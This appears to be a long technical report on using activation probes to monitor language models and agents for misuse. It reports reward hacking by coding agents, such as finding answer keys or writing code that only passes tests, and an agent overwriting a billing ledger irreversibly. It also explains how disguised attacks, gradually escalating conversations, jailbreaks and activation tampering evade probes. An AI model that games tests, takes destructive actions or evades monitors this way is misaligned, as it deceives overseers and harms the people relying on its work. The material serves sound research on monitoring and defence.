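Some operators won't need the rolling window. On 12 public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design. A company whose assistant only receives short questions may have no reason to use anything more complex than that probe.

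### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

In a cascade, a probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. The probe scores each prompt, and the operator sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system lets a prompt through if it scores at or below τ₁, flags it if it scores at or above τ₂, and sends anything in between to the language model. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a request for a pasta recipe might score −6 and pass, while a request for working ransomware might score 7 and get flagged. A request to scan a network for open ports might score 0.5 and go to the language model.

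One way to choose the thresholds is to start by sending every validation prompt to the language model, then reassign prompts from both ends of the probe's scale to the probe, always taking those that add the least error for each language model call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either the probe or the language model alone.

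The rolling-window probe alone costs over 10,000 times less than a prompted language model. When it deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than Flash or the probe alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. But an appendix to the study puts the deferred share at about 3%, and the error bars are wide enough that the ranking by error could change. The saving is large with either share, because Flash processes only a small part of the traffic.

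The error figures need more care than the costs. A weighted error of 2.64% does not mean that the probe misses 2.64% of attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They reasoned that real attacks are rare and that users would not put up with many interruptions. The probe's actual miss rates are much higher:

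| Test | Missed by the rolling-window probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe matches Flash on plain requests but misses about twice as many of the gradual and disguised ones. Whether it is "comparable" to a language model depends on how much a missed attack matters. An earlier version of the analysis gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The probe came out ahead of Flash on that measure, by 0.88% to 1.32%, even though it missed 70% of the disguised attacks. The researchers raised the weight because the miss rates were so high. Operators of other systems should choose their own weights before looking at any ranking.

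Training probes on more varied data and changing their design helped with long prompts, but disguised requests and conversations that gradually turn malicious remain unsolved problems. Determined attackers can still defeat both probes and monitors that use language models.

The study does not describe any of its datasets as containing images, although Gemini accepts them. The error rates therefore apply to text and code, and a company whose assistant accepts photographs would have to measure the error rates for its own system.

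### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

The Gemini probes classify each prompt as a whole. This is too coarse for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line. If a user makes a harmful request and the agent refuses, the operator wants the probe to flag the request but stop flagging in time for the refusal to reach the user.

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI described a probe that aims to do this for its own model, Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam at every token and compresses that layer's 5,120 numbers to 64. A small recurrent network then uses these 64 numbers to update a running summary of the conversation. The summary resembles the moving average in the Gemini study, except that the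 network learns what to keep and what to drop. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam has 501 billion.

The labels matter as much as the design. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request, one action or one explanation. It then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk and labelled the chunk only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. This produced over a million labelled chunks, more than 300 times the number of examples in the Gemini training set. Accuracy was still improving at that size.

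Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with language models that read the text of each chunk and its context. They set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, the best of the language models, caught 72.7%. When the limit was lowered to 1%, these figures fell to 65.0% and 27.7%.

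This lead is smaller than it looks. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. The two were nearly level in the share of harmful conversations they flagged at any point, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe was also trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test set's labels, while the text monitors were given only a written policy. On single requests from another benchmark, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false alarm rates. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a well-trained probe is good at locating harm within a long conversation.

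An experiment that varied only the training labels supports this. It compared probes trained on a label for each chunk with probes trained on one label per conversation. The scores are a variant of AUROC that counts only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms, and 0.5 again means guessing. At one learning rate, the chunk-label probe scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, while the conversation-label probe scored only 0.64. The conversation-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947, so a probe can be excellent at recognising harmful conversations and still be poor at locating the harm within them.

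Even with chunk labels, the probe often raises the alarm late. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, it raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, within that chunk in 1,586, and after it in 795. It never raised an alarm in the other 168. If an agent has already done something harmful, such as deleting a database, a late alarm is useful mainly for investigating what happened.

The probe also flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. The researchers read some of these apparent false alarms and thought many looked harmful, so the labelling model may have mislabelled some of them. The running summary may also keep the score high for a while after a harmful request, which would make it harder to let a refusal through.

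Two further tests come closer to real use. In the first, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some a million tokens long. The text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%, although they judged each session as a whole instead of continuously. The second test replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker that had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts. If every flagged attack counts as blocked, its success rate falls to 0.56%. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

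A company that wants to copy this approach needs examples from its own users. The probe scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor conversations when it was trained only on synthetic conversations generated by Reflection AI, and 0.84 when it was trained on a mixed set of about the same size. Alfano and colleagues, like the Gemini team, describe only text inputs, including code and tool output.

### What it costs to run a probe on live traffic

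The researchers estimate that the Iris probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3 needs around 208 billion for each new token it processes. The arithmetic is only part of the probe's overhead, because the deployed system also has to copy the activations out of the model, score them and hold back the reply until the score arrives.

Alfano and colleagues measured the effect with Beam running on four graphics processors (GPUs) and 64 users at once:

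| Set-up | Loss of output | Median total response time |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 3.16 s |
| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 s |
| Probe on a fifth GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 s |

The paper's headline figure of 0.6% doesn't account for the fifth GPU. Five GPUs produced slightly less than four did without a probe, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. On these numbers, sharing looks like the better option unless the extra GPU can also serve other copies of the model, though sharing lengthened the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Either arrangement adds far less overhead than a second language model would.

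An operator also has to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library that supports both options. An "inline" probe runs as part of generating the reply and can stop it. An "asynchronous" probe runs alongside and can only report. The delay that inline probes add at each step is roughly

Δ ≈ Σ m(t_c + t_p)

where the sum runs over the probes, m is the number of activations a probe reads at that step, t_c is the time to copy one and t_p is the time to score it. If one probe reads one activation per step and the two times add up to 0.2 milliseconds, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 0.2 seconds longer.

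Probes can also crash or take too long. The operator has to decide in advance whether the reply will then continue unchecked ("failing open") or be cut off ("failing closed"). A company that advertises its safety probe should be able to tell an auditor which it chose. Even when a probe raises an alarm, the reply may not stop immediately. Khatri warns that on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, at least one more token will follow the one that triggered the alarm. Reflection AI avoids this by releasing each token only after the probe has scored it, which accounts for some of the delay it measured.

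### Probes for reward hacking

Operators may also want to catch a model that misbehaves without a malicious user. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. A coding agent might find the answer key, or write a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for this behaviour.

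The researchers used the difference in means on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represents, they looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One is about computer makers who optimise their machines for speed tests, and another is about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither is much like the code examples, which suggests that the direction captures something broader than a coding habit. Goodfire reports that the probes work well beyond the data they were trained on. They also catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

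That is still evidence about what the direction correlates with. The claim that models "know" they are cheating is stronger, and supporting it would require a causal test showing that this information affects the model's behavior.

The same work found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. These figures depend on a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently. Many people would regard those as less serious than stealing an answer key.

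Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells interpretability software. Its value also depends on whether AI developers believe that such methods work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and describes the company as backed by Anthropic. The findings may still be right, but customers should want an independent test on their own agents. The same applies to the results from Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which tested probes on their own models.

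### What an alert is worth when harm is rare

In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, about 8% of the probe's alarms were correct. If only 100 are harmful, a probe that detects 95% of them and has the same 1% false alarm rate raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct.

Real probes have the same problem. The rolling-window probe in the Gemini study flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. With 100 attacks in a million requests, it would raise about 91 correct alerts and 7,000 false ones, so 1.3% of its alerts would be real. A probe that detected 95% of attacks would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alerts to be real.

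This is a much stronger argument against automatically blocking users after a single alert than against using probes at all. A probe that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones lets the operator ignore about 99% of the traffic while missing only five of the 100 harmful requests. If a language model with the same error rates then reads the 10,094 flagged requests, it flags about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. A harmless question from a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a system to find its weaknesses) may well mislead both, so the true share is probably lower.

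The same probe's alerts would be much more reliable if the problem were common. If half of an agent's attempts involve reward hacking, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will be correct in 99% of its alerts. A developer could then act on individual alerts, for example by pausing a training run. A vendor's figure for the share of correct alerts therefore means little without the share of harmful cases in the data used to calculate it.

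In the rare-harm example, an alert raises the odds that a request is harmful from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A probe like Reflection AI's also shows the operator where to start reading. In one artificial test conversation, a user asked an agent to run a "sanitization pass" as part of routine offboarding work. The instructions included overwriting a billing ledger with random data so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged both the request and the chunk containing the agent's reasoning and command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

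The operator can't tell from the highlighted tokens whether the score rose because of the wording, the irreversible command or something earlier in the conversation, or whether the user had permission to delete the ledger. If the probe had flagged only the request, the operator also wouldn't know whether the agent was going to carry it out. Someone who reads the conversation can see that the command destroys financial records, but that explanation comes from the text rather than the probe's score.

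## What a probe's score does and does not show

Recognising a harmful request, as the Gemini probes do, is a different task from predicting an unsafe reply, and a probe can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an audit for Fujitsu Research, measured the difference by testing probes on four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B), using text only.

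### One request, two scores

In one test, a user asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and Llama replied, "I can't fulfill that request." A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored the request 0.998. Another probe on the same layer, trained to predict unsafe replies, scored it 0.069. Both probes were right, because the request was harmful and the reply was safe.

The company needs the 0.998 score if it wants to block harmful requests. But if it used that score to measure how often its model misbehaves, it would count a successful refusal as a near-certain failure.

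A model can also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add formatting tokens, the activations clustered by whether the model refused.

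Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along each direction while asking them whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it made the models refuse ordinary harmless requests. This suggests that a refusal direction taken at the last input token, like the one D'Incà and colleagues computed, mostly reflects refusal rather than harmfulness, even if every example used to compute it was also harmful.

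### Eleven checks

Li and colleagues propose eleven checks, which they match to three kinds of claim about a probe:

| Claim | What the check asks | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Do the training examples show the intended property? | Varied, balanced examples | Partly met |
| Prediction | Does the best layer lie in the middle or later part of the model? | 25–80% of the way through | Met |
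| Prediction | Does the probe survive rewording? | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 | Met |
| Prediction | Does it work on new categories of harm? | AUROC of at least 0.75 | Met |
| Prediction | Does it work when text length can't help? | AUROC changes by at most 0.05 | Partly met |
| Prediction | Does it work on real users' conversations? | AUROC of at least 0.70 | Partly met |
| Prediction | Does it beat a classifier that sees only the token vectors before the first layer? | By at least 0.10 | Met |
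| Prediction | Does it fail, as it should, after training on shuffled labels? | AUROC of 0.45–0.55 | Met |
| Robustness | How much does tampering with the activations hurt it? | None | Reported only |
| Causation | Do three causal methods agree? | Rank correlation of at least 0.6 for every pair | Not met on any model |
| Causation | Does removing the direction leave other abilities intact? | Small losses only | Met on Llama, not on Qwen3; two models untested |

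Some of the checks sound obvious, but they need writing down because the project has made the mistakes they would catch. Its data-loading code once returned placeholder strings instead of real examples, and the probe got a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders. In another comparison, the same classifier supplied both the labels and the scores the probe was compared against, so the classifier also got 1.00.

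Passing a check doesn't rule out every problem the check was meant to catch. In the audit's main scenario, numbers in the text around each request correlated with the labels, so a probe could have scored well by relying on the numbers. The rewording check missed this because it left the numbers in place. Also, only 820 of the 4,000 items had a suitable rewording. Li and colleagues disclose these problems and later ran a separate study without the numbering cue.

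The stress tests showed that someone who can alter a model's activations directly can make these probes rank harmless requests as more harmful than harmful ones.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

The main scenario contained 1,000 requests, surrounded by wording that suggested either a test or ordinary use. The probe's AUROC for harmful requests was about 0.4 higher than that of the first baseline, a list of 16 text patterns that detect refusals. But that baseline scored between 0.31 and 0.49 on the four models, which is worse than guessing, so outperforming it is only weak evidence that the probe works well.

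Safety judges, which are language models trained or instructed to classify text as safe or unsafe, are a more serious alternative. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Harmful requests | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Three safety judges, pooled | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Best single judge for each task | 0.965 | 0.842 |

The probe clearly beats the pooled judges at recognising harmful requests, but not at predicting unsafe replies. The judges had an advantage on the second task because they could read the reply.

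Much of the probe's lead on harmful requests comes from how the researchers pooled the three judges. They took the highest danger score from any judge, so one overcautious judge can distort the ranking. The pool scored only 0.77 on Gemma's requests, and without Gemma the probe's average lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03. Against the best single judge, the probe's lead is 0.018. Li and colleagues chose that judge, and the best type of probe for each model, after seeing the test results, so this small lead and the probe's deficit of about 0.01 on replies are both weak evidence.

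In a further check with a larger judge, the probe on Qwen3 led by 0.030. The researchers had first calculated a lead of 0.818 because they read the judge's scores in the wrong direction. An auditor who saw only the first figure would have needed the judge's raw scores to find the mistake.

### What else could produce a good score

In another scenario, which changed the conversational persona, the probes beat the original comparison method in 11 of 12 tests. Li and colleagues then tried to predict the same labels from nothing but the length of the model's reply:

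| Model | Probe | Reply length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

Length did better than the probe on three of the four models, perhaps because refusals tend to be short. The probes' earlier success is therefore poor evidence that they were detecting anything about safety, although this result doesn't prove that they were detecting length.

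On code-switched requests, which mix two languages, probes trained on English averaged 0.503, almost exactly chance. Retraining them on ten languages gave 0.497, so missing languages in the training data don't seem to be the main problem. The items listed as English scored no better, at 0.47 to 0.58. There may be a problem with the labels or the task, so it would be premature to conclude that these probes can't handle mixed languages.

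The labels were doubtful in a scenario about sycophancy, where a user presses the model over several turns to agree. Three judges labelled the same replies, and their agreement averaged only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two judges agreed well with each other (0.80), but the third agreed with neither. A probe's low score in this scenario could therefore be due to a bad probe or bad labels.

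A probe can also score well by recognizing how harmful requests are phrased, without detecting the harm itself. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes that scored above 98% on new examples from the same datasets. It then replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these requests as harmful. Rephrasing the innocent versions removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in those datasets.

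A probe for harmful requests can detect more than alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on a dataset where such words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on this dataset and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second. On the second dataset, however, they flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the appearance of harm still affected them.

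### Controls for images

This problem is worse with images, because a label can be predictable from the image alone, the text alone or an accident of how the dataset was built. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined five public benchmarks in which safety is supposed to depend on both image and request. On one of them, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe examples perfectly using coarse colour statistics. On two others, a probe without access to the request scored 0.88 to 0.90 on new images.

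A probe on the image tokens cannot detect the request if the image comes first, because each token in the multimodal models studied can draw only on the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the requests, which left the activations at the image tokens exactly the same.

They next paired harmless and harmful requests with identical photographs, so that the probe could not infer the label from the image, and then replaced every photograph with a plain gray canvas. The probe on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.9390 with the photographs and 0.9645 without them. After they removed every pair that contained a word from an 80-word list of hazards, the gray-canvas probe still scored 0.976.

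A better control combines two scenes with two requests. For example, the model is shown a dish of either fresh or spoiled food and asked either to describe it or to explain how to serve it. Only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A probe that reads only the request gives both serving requests the same score, and one that reads only the image gives both requests about the spoiled food the same score. If ties are broken at random, either probe ranks the unsafe combination highest at most half the time.

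Probes on intermediate layers succeeded in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for a smaller model, SmolVLM2-2.2B. This is good evidence that the models' activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but not that the models combined the two. A probe given both sets of activations from separate runs on the image and the text still succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups, respectively, so the probe could do most of the combining itself.

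A probe's score also depends on how researchers divide the data between training and testing. When one benchmark was split by request, 58.5% of the records could share an image with the training data. Under that split, a lookup based on image file size predicted every test label correctly, and a probe caught 88.0% of the unsafe cases. When training and testing shared no images, the probe caught 29.9%. Only the second figure is any guide to how the probe would perform on new uploads to the company's photo assistant.

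### A probe trained on the model's replies

The weak results on predicting behaviour came from probes trained to recognise harmful requests, so they don't show that behaviour is unpredictable. In their later study, Li and colleagues trained new probes on labels for the model's replies. They fixed the layer in advance, kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split, and read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

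| Model | Unsafe replies per 1,000 requests | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column matters most, because a probe can predict behaviour fairly well just by detecting harmful requests. Half of the 1,000 requests were harmful. Suppose all 49 of Llama's unsafe replies were to harmful requests, and a probe gives every harmful request the same high score and every harmless one the same low score. The probe ranks each unsafe case above the 500 harmless requests and ties it with the 451 harmful requests that got safe replies. If a tie counts as half, the probe's AUROC for behaviour is (500 + 225.5)/951, or about 0.76, even though it can't distinguish one harmful request from another.

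Among harmful requests only, that probe would score 0.5. The new probe scored 0.973 on Llama, so it does separate the harmful requests that Llama refuses from those it answers unsafely. This result is strong, and it is useful because an operator could act on the prediction before the model generates a reply, which isn't possible with a judge that needs to read the reply.

These scores still call for caution because judge models labelled the replies and nobody checked the labels by hand. A reply counted as unsafe if at least three of the four judges voted "unsafe". Llama's score also rests on only 49 unsafe replies. It was 0.808 when the prompts lacked Llama's chat format, but the replies, and therefore the labels, were also different. The scores for the other three models were noticeably worse.

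The later study also tested how well its probes recognized harmful requests in 800 prompts from an outside source. The probes scored 0.873 to 0.886 without retraining, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.607. These results are much more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, and suggest that careful training and testing can avoid some of the failures Wang and colleagues found. The test did not measure how well the probes predict replies on outside data, because the source had labels only for the requests.

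### Three causal methods that disagree

Even the probe that scored 0.983 might detect something that does not affect the model's decision. Researchers can test this by altering activations or estimating the effect of altering them.

Ablation is the test from the earlier example of the cleaning products, which removes a probe's direction from the activations. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Patching every activation in turn would take a very long time, so attribution patching estimates the effects from slopes instead:

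effect ≈ (a′ − a)·∇m

Here a and a′ are the activations on the two inputs, m is a measure of the output, and ∇m is how quickly m changes with each number in a. If the two activations differ by 2 along some direction and m rises by 0.3 per unit along it, the estimated effect is 0.6.

A learned intervention selects a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour. In distributed alignment search (DAS), training looks for a direction along which swapping the activation components of two inputs also swaps the model's behaviour on them. For example, if a harmless request receives the component from a harmful one, the model should refuse the harmless request.

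Li and colleagues measured an effect size for each prompt using attribution patching, one-dimensional DAS and ordinary steering along a probe's direction. They checked whether all three methods ranked the prompts in a similar order, and the check failed on all four models. Steering and DAS had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.80, but some agreement is unsurprising because the two methods are related. Attribution patching showed essentially no agreement with either of them, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.05.

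The check can fail even when the causal effect is large, so this failure does not by itself show that the effect is small or absent. In a separate test on Llama and Gemma, interventions changed refusal rates by 70.8 and 45.8 percentage points on new examples, yet the three methods still disagreed. They may be measuring different things, since the prompts that respond most to a large intervention need not be the ones most sensitive to a small change. Because the methods disagree, no single method's ranking can be presented as the explanation of which prompts depend on the probe's direction.

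The other causal check, which tests whether removing a direction damages unrelated abilities, is also less decisive than a pass or fail suggests. Qwen3 failed because its accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from 25% to 22%, a difference of three answers.

### Readable information with no measurable effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when during training a readable direction starts to affect behaviour. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. It tested eight snapshots of each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on simple tasks that contrast different answer formats.

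At the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps, probes could already decode the relevant variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in models of every size. The models' answers took much longer to reflect it. For the largest model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last snapshot, after 143,000 steps.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding random directions. Steering had no measurable effect on the correct answer's score in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and snapshot. In four combinations at early snapshots, steering towards the correct answer made it less likely. Steering helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by the next snapshot.

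The title implies that influence appears late, but this experiment mostly found no influence, and none of the effects after step 8,000 were significant. The five significant effects may not mean much either, since about two of the 48 comparisons would pass a cutoff of two standard deviations by chance. For the two largest models, the test's noise was also bigger than the largest effect in the study, so the test could have missed a small real effect.

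The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction. It is weaker evidence about safety probes on finished chat models, because the tasks were simple and a partial replication on another model family, OLMo-2, gave only weak support. The probe's ability to read the label early may also be less impressive if the prompt already made the label obvious.

### Removing a direction is not removing the information

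Even a successful push along a direction leaves open whether the model normally needs it. One proposed remedy is a necessity check, which ablates the direction and measures whether the behaviour becomes rarer. If ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither a large change in the replies nor the lack of any change shows whether the model needs what the probe reads.

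Suppose a model stores "harmful" twice, so that a harmful request produces the activation (1, 1) and a harmless one (0, 0), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the second number perfectly. The model's behaviour collapses if later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second. In both cases the activations still contain the information about harm, so the experiment does not test whether the model can work without it.

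Jiang found that in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a newly trained probe usually did as well as the original after one direction was removed. A better test is to remove a direction, train a new probe, remove that probe's direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. The control removes the same number of random directions.

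On two of the tasks, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, which made the information look irrelevant. But removing the whole set of directions reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten comparisons, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. In the tenth comparison, one training run lost no accuracy, even though linear probes could no longer recover the answer. That model may have stored the answer in a form that linear probes miss, or may not have needed it at that layer.

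These models are far smaller than a deployed assistant, and the repeated removal often eliminated more than half of the available directions. But training one more probe after an ablation takes little compute, so anyone who reports a necessity check should do it.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's weights alone didn't show which of its features also mattered to the model.

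Causal tests sometimes give a clear answer. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues asked multimodal models whether an image and a request were safe together, removing one direction around a particular layer erased most of the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Removing the direction that the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No" did not have this effect. So the first direction seems to affect the judgment of safety, not just the word that expresses it. The test doesn't show whether that direction also controls what a model does when it isn't asked for a verdict.

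### When a monitor only needs to predict

An operator might reply that this causal work doesn't matter for a monitor. A barometer helps to predict storms, even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Xun draws a similar conclusion from the Pythia results, which support using probes for monitoring much more than for steering.

As with the decision to block uploads, the reply is good if the company uses the score only to choose which requests a person or another model should review, and checks the error rates on its own traffic.

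It can even help if the model doesn't rely on the direction a probe reads, because a probe that tracks refusal is likely to fail in the same cases where the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also remained after retraining meant to make the model accept harmful requests.

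A probe's threshold can stop working when the inputs change in a way that the test sample didn't cover. Suppose harmless requests score 1 and 2 and harmful ones 3 and 4, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. If a new kind of photograph adds 3 to every score, the old threshold flags every request, but a threshold of 5.5 separates them again. If the photograph instead changes the scores to 5 and 7 for harmless requests and 4 and 6 for harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

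Zhang and colleagues found both problems when they moved probes between two image benchmarks. In one direction, a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless cases flagged 55–80% of them on the new benchmark. Resetting the threshold on the new data brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6–14% of the hazards, a failure that an operator monitoring only false alarms would miss. The probes' AUROC had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.67, so they no longer reliably ranked hazards above harmless cases. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, barely improved the result.

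In Wang and colleagues' text experiments, one probe scored 99.4% on familiar data but missed every harmful request in another standard collection. That collection contains only harmful requests, so the probe's accuracy on it can't show whether a new threshold would have helped. Ordinary test accuracy also didn't predict the Gemini probes' failure when the inputs changed to long prompts.

Changing the model can hurt a probe's performance less than changing the inputs. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models that developers had built from those base models. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the original test set. Geometry explains part of this, because a rotation of 35 degrees would leave a probe with cos 35°, or 82%, of the original separation.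 The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98%. These results give the company a reason to test the old probe after an update before collecting new labels, but they don't guarantee that it will still work.

Some understanding of what a probe relies on is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about prediction, because it shows which changes to test. A probe that relies on phrasing may well fail when the text is reworded, and one that relies on the look of the images in one dataset may well fail on photographs from a new source. Finding out what a probe relies on requires controls such as the gray canvas and the bread recipe, which take much less work than tracing the model's computation.

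The barometer argument also assumes that the company only monitors the probe's score. AutoSteer and similar systems steer the model when the score is high, so a company that uses one also needs evidence that the steering has the intended effect.

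## What steering changes, and whether it explains anything

Steering can provide causal evidence that a probe can't. Suppose adding a vector makes the company's model refuse more often, subtracting it makes the model refuse less often, and random vectors of the same length do neither. The company then has good evidence that this direction affects refusal. It doesn't have good evidence that it has found the model's own representation of harm, because very different vectors can have the same effect.

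### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation, and its later layers use only the first to decide whether to refuse. Steering with either (1, 0) or (1, 5) raises the first number by 1, so the model refuses equally often in both cases. Steering with (1, 5) also adds 5 to the second number, which has no effect on the output. An engineer who tried only (1, 5) would see it work and have no reason to suspect that most of the vector is irrelevant.

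In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned this into a general result. Let o be the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. For a small push αv, the new scores are approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is a matrix that gives the change in each output score per unit change in each number of the activation h. If a vector v₀ has no effect on any score, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. In the example, v₀ is (0, 5). Adding any multiple of v₀ has the same result, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour, and steering experiments can't single out one of them.

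The theorem explicitly assumes that the layers are smooth enough to have slopes, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. The proof also needs the linear approximation and at least one direction that affects no output, but such a direction may not exist. A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in an activation, so every direction could affect the score of some token. The slopes also change from prompt to prompt, so a direction that does nothing for one prompt may affect the output for another.

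Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice the outputs depend on few directions, and they estimate 57 to 63 effective directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But this estimate measures how activations varied across 200 prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether it matches how the outputs respond. If they used one activation per prompt, the estimate could not have exceeded 199 for any model.

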